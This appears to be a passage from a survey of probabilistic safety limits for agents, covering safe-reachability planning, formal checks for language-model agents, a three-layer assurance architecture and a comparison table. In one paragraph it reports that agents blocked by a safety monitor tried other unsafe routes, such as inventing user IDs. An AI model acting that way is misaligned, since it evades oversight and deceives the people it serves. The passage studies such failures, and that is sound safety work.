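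- Goal beliefs, in which P(goal reached) > 1 − δ₁.
- Safe beliefs, in which P(unsafe state) < δ₂.

The robot must reach a goal belief within a fixed number of steps, and every belief on the way must be safe. Both conditions must hold for every sequence of observations it could receive.

In one example, a robot picks up a cup and must end up more than 80% sure that it is holding the cup and less than 20% likely to have hit the shelf. The left hand succeeds 90% of the time and the right hand 85%, and each has a 10% chance of a collision. A planner with a 20% limit on the average risk chooses the left hand. So does a planner that rewards success and penalizes collisions, whatever the size of the reward or penalty, because both hands are equally likely to cause a collision.

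However, if the robot uses its left hand and then sees no cup in it, the chance that it has hit the shelf rises to 28% and the chance that it has the cup falls to 72%. Both figures break the limits, so the safe-reachability rule requires the right hand.

Wang and colleagues present this as a better guarantee of safety and success. But on a single attempt, the right hand is just as likely to hit the shelf and less likely to get the cup. The rule improves what the robot can conclude after a bad reading but doesn't reduce its chance of a collision. This improvement is more valuable if the robot checks its belief before doing something dangerous and can still turn back.

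The rule is too strict for the Tiger problem. Suppose the goal is to be more than 90% sure where the tiger is by the deadline. Listening is safe, but the growls could keep cancelling out until then. This is very unlikely with ten listens, but the rule must hold for every sequence of observations, however unlikely. If the goal is instead to find the treasure, and the agent can see what is behind the door it opens, an agent that opens the wrong door is certain that it has failed, so the rule amounts to the worst-case ban.

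To find a policy, the researchers' program first looks for a plan that works for one convenient sequence of observations. It then tries to extend the plan to every other observation the robot might receive. If it can't, it rules out the part that failed and searches again. A simulated kitchen with 24 squares and a limit of 20 steps had roughly 10²¹ possible plans, but the program checked only about 120 in the largest test. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

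### Probabilistic limits for language-model agents

Formal limits of this kind are still rare for language-model agents. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents' plans. Thirteen relied on temporal logic, and only one, ProbGuard, relied mainly on a probabilistic method. None used a tool such as PRISM to check PCTL formulas against the plans of a language-model agent. The reviewers suggest what such a formula could express, for example that an agent has less than a 1% chance of accessing data without first authenticating:

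P<0.01 [¬authenticated U (access ∧ ¬authenticated)]

The review probably undercounts this work. A single reviewer screened the studies, and a later check found ten relevant ones that the original search had missed. One of the ten is AgentGuard, which learns a model of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs and checks probabilities against that model. The count also leaves out limits that designers state without using a formal logic, such as KnowNo's target success rate.

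A checker is also of little use if the formula doesn't match what the designer meant. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output followed the language's rules 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. In a separate test with temporal logic, a translation tool was right 44.4% of the time on its own and 86.1% when a person helped resolve ambiguities. GPT-4o is an old model, and neither test used PCTL, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models would write probability limits.

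Most of the monitors in the review check single actions or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that handle customer requests, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents tried other unsafe routes, such as inventing user IDs. The study covered only two open models and has not been repeated, but it illustrates how a limit on actions can fail to produce safe, finished tasks.

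In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that a yes-or-no guarantee for a whole language-model agent is ill-defined, partly because the same instruction can lead to different plans. They propose three separate checks, each with its own probability of success. The first checks the plan against the user's instructions and policies, the second checks that the agent is certified for its surroundings, and the third keeps the agent's movements safe.

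The researchers give the example of a care robot whose three checks have success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. The failure rates add up to 5% + 10% + 8% = 23%, so the chance that all three checks succeed is at least 77%. If the failures were independent, it would be about 79%. It could be higher, such as 86% in one of the researchers' examples, if the earlier checks removed plans that would have failed later. None of these figures meets a 10% limit on failure for the whole system, even though each check fails at most 10% of the time.

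Measuring the real probabilities is an open problem because an agent's steps depend on one another, checks that use the same language model may fail together, and each new model requires new measurements. Bensalem and colleagues therefore describe their bounds as a target for certification, not certificates that developers can already use.

### Eight limits compared

Five of the eight limits in the table apply to single acts, so a designer has to know how many acts the agent will take before estimating the risk of a whole run. Only Alice's limit lets an agent take an act that is certain to fail, because it restricts the average and not the individual act.

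| Case | What counts as an error | Over what span | Whose probability | What happens when the limit is not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield for the two doors | Opening the tiger's door | Each opening | The planner's belief | The agent listens |
| Diagnosis with a spending cap | Naming the wrong disease | Each verdict | A belief based on known response rates | The doctor gathers more evidence, or gives no verdict |
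| Alice and Bob | Alice fires alone | Average over the times Alice fires | Frequency, given a known rate of message loss | The designer must change the plan; Alice may still fire after a "No" |
| Rover with a chance constraint | Any listed failure, such as a crash | Whole mission | The planner's model of the rover and terrain | The planner rejects the policy and looks for a safer one |
| KnowNo | The right action is missing from the options kept | Whole task, averaged over tasks | Frequency, estimated from past tasks | The robot asks a person if several options remain |
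| Language model with a stated threshold | A wrong answer | Each answer | The model's own confidence | The model should decline to answer |
| CATWAY, with losses that imply a threshold | Executing an ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe instruction | Each use of a skill | An estimate from the model's votes and ratings, fitted to labelled examples | The robot asks or refuses |
| Bayesian guardrail | Harm from a proposed action | Each action | The most pessimistic theory that is still plausible | The guardrail blocks the action |
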